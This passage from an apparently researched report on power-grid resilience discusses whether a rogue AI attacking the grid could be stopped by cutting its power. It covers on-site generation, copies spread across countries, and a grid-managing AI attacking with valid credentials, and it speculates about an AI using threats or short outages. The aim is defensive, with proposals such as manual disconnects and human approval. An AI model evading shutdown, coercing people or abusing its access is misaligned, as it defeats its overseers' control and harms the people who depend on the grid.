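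Local generation would serve about a tenth of demand in the ten damaged districts, saving only 2.4 of the 24 load-hours. But it is the only supply available there, because closing breakers by hand cannot restore power to a district until its substation is repaired. A local generator that can run for weeks on delivered fuel would keep the water pumps and the heating network going. In severe frost, this may determine whether the buildings are still habitable when the substation is repaired.

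What fails first depends on the season. In winter, heating would probably become the most urgent problem within two or three days, before most fuel stores run out. In mild weather, fuel and repair crews are more likely to be the weak point, particularly if drones return to the same sites.

### Could a blackout stop the attacker?

An AI needs electricity, so it might hesitate to black out the grid that powers its own computers. People might also be able to stop it by cutting its power, but neither safeguard is very reliable.

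Running an attack takes little energy. A typical Zero Energy run cost $168. Even if all of that had gone to electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would have bought only 1,680 kilowatt-hours, which the 19 customers of the Redwood Coast microgrid use in ten hours. The actual energy use must be far lower, since most of the cost is for chips, buildings and staff.

A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts. The average home battery in Puerto Rico would run it for less than two hours, but Redwood Coast's battery could run it for about 37 days. The strongest models may need several such servers. Training a new model takes far more power, so a long blackout could prevent an AI from improving itself but leave it able to continue an attack.

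The servers also don't have to be near the target. A blackout in one country doesn't affect a data centre in another, and an AI that had copied itself to several countries could lose most of its copies and keep running.

Many data centres can run through a local blackout, usually on diesel generators, until the fuel runs out. At 3.5 kilowatt-hours per litre, a 100-megawatt site burns almost 690,000 litres of diesel a day, enough to fill about 23 road tankers. In a national emergency, governments could shut down such a site within days by sending its diesel to hospitals instead.

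The fuel supply of an on-site gas plant is harder to cut off. The AI company xAI brought in gas turbines for its data centre in Memphis because the grid could not supply enough power in time. In July 2025 the county health department permitted 15 turbines there with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts, almost four times Zhytomyr's average demand. Other developers have planned gas plants for the same reason. None of these companies did so to protect an AI from its owners, but a site with its own gas plant keeps running when the utility opens its breakers. To stop it from outside, someone would have to shut off the gas, and the same pipeline may supply heating plants and homes.

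People with access to a data centre can still switch it off, whatever its source of power. On-site generation therefore matters most when those people are unwilling to switch it off, unaware of the problem, or locked out. Governments could require large data centres to have a manual disconnect that works without software and to test it regularly, which would cost little compared with the on-site turbines.

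Michael Vermeer of RAND examined more drastic responses in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025): a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics and power systems; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialised AI tools that would hunt the rogue system. He found serious problems with all three. The explosion would cause the kind of blackout that a resilient grid is meant to prevent, and an internet shutdown would also cut the links that grid operators and repair crews depend on. Part of a pulse's damage comes from currents in long power lines, so a data centre with its own generators might escape some of it.

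Fragmenting the grid makes it harder to shut down an attacking AI by cutting its power. Hundreds of islands with their own generation mean hundreds of places where a server can stay on, and no single control room could disconnect them all. Planners can reduce the problem by leaving data centres off the lists of critical load unless they run something essential, such as emergency communications. But the more a country fragments its grid, the less able it is to cut power everywhere at once. Fragmentation still looks like the better choice, because a deliberate nationwide blackout is certain to hurt people and very unlikely to reach every copy of the AI.

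An AI's dependence on the grid might protect people for a time. A system that still needed human-run power stations and chip factories would have reason to avoid destroying them, and might instead use threats or short, reversible outages. This is speculation about motives. The AI's dependence would not protect people against a state that used AI as a tool, and any protection would weaken as more data centres generate their own power.

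### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders have the same models as attackers. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that AI allows people to find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Maintainers of Linux, an operating system that many industrial devices use, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. AISI used several models to search a test version of its own research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real faults in two weeks.

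This should help office networks a good deal, but grid equipment much less. A manufacturer may fix a controller's code in a day, but someone still has to install the update on every controller without interrupting supply. If each site takes one technician a day, the 545 gas-engine sites need 545 days of technician work. Owners who left default passwords in place for years are unlikely to install monthly updates promptly.

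Grid companies also have to be more careful with AI than attackers do. An attacker's AI can usually try again after a bad guess, but a defender's AI that wrongly flags a substation as compromised and disconnects it causes an outage. David Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expects AI-assisted attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up.

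AI is more promising for repair, because a person can check its advice before acting on it. Suppose restoring a substation after an attack takes two hours of travel, twelve hours to work out what the attacker changed, and one hour of switching. If an AI that reads the equipment's records cuts the twelve hours to one, each job takes four hours instead of 15, and the same crews could restore nearly four times as many substations in the same time. An AI could also keep recalculating which islands are safe to join as lines return to service.

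AI helps much less with physical repairs. Faster diagnosis hardly matters when a new transformer takes more than two years to arrive. Of the three cases above, AI-assisted repair would help most against the continuing cyberattack and least in the districts whose substations were destroyed.

A few people in a control room cannot balance thousands of batteries, solar panels and gas engines by hand, so dispersed grids are likely to rely on automated management sooner than centralised ones, and this dependence could become serious. If the AI managing the grid runs in a distant data centre, a lost connection could leave each island with equipment that nobody there has practised operating. If many grid companies use the same model, one flaw in it could affect all of them, even if they have spent years diversifying their inverters to avoid common-cause failure.

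An AI that already manages the grid could attack it without breaking in. It would have valid passwords and detailed knowledge of the equipment, and operators would be used to following its instructions. The most direct protection is to limit what it can do. For instance, the AI could propose switching operations, while a separate, simple device could block dangerous commands. People would have to approve the rare actions that could black out a whole district. Requiring approval slows the system down a little, and staff may start approving everything out of habit.

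Corrupted advice could be harder to spot than a dangerous command. Help Net Security describes fast16, a sabotage program with parts dating from 2005 that falsified the results of engineering simulations without alerting the engineers. A falsified grid calculation could lead operators to believe that two islands are safe to join when they aren't. Operators would catch many such errors by comparing the result with one from another supplier's program, or by measuring voltage and frequency on both sides of the switch before closing it.

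Each island also needs a way to run without AI. Automatic relays can still shed load, and generators can share changes in demand by fixed rules, as they have for decades. Staff could run the island this way with paper instructions and a radio, though they would serve fewer customers, perhaps only the critical load. They would have to practise with the AI switched off at least once or twice a year, and the first few attempts will probably go about as badly as the first exercises at US military bases.
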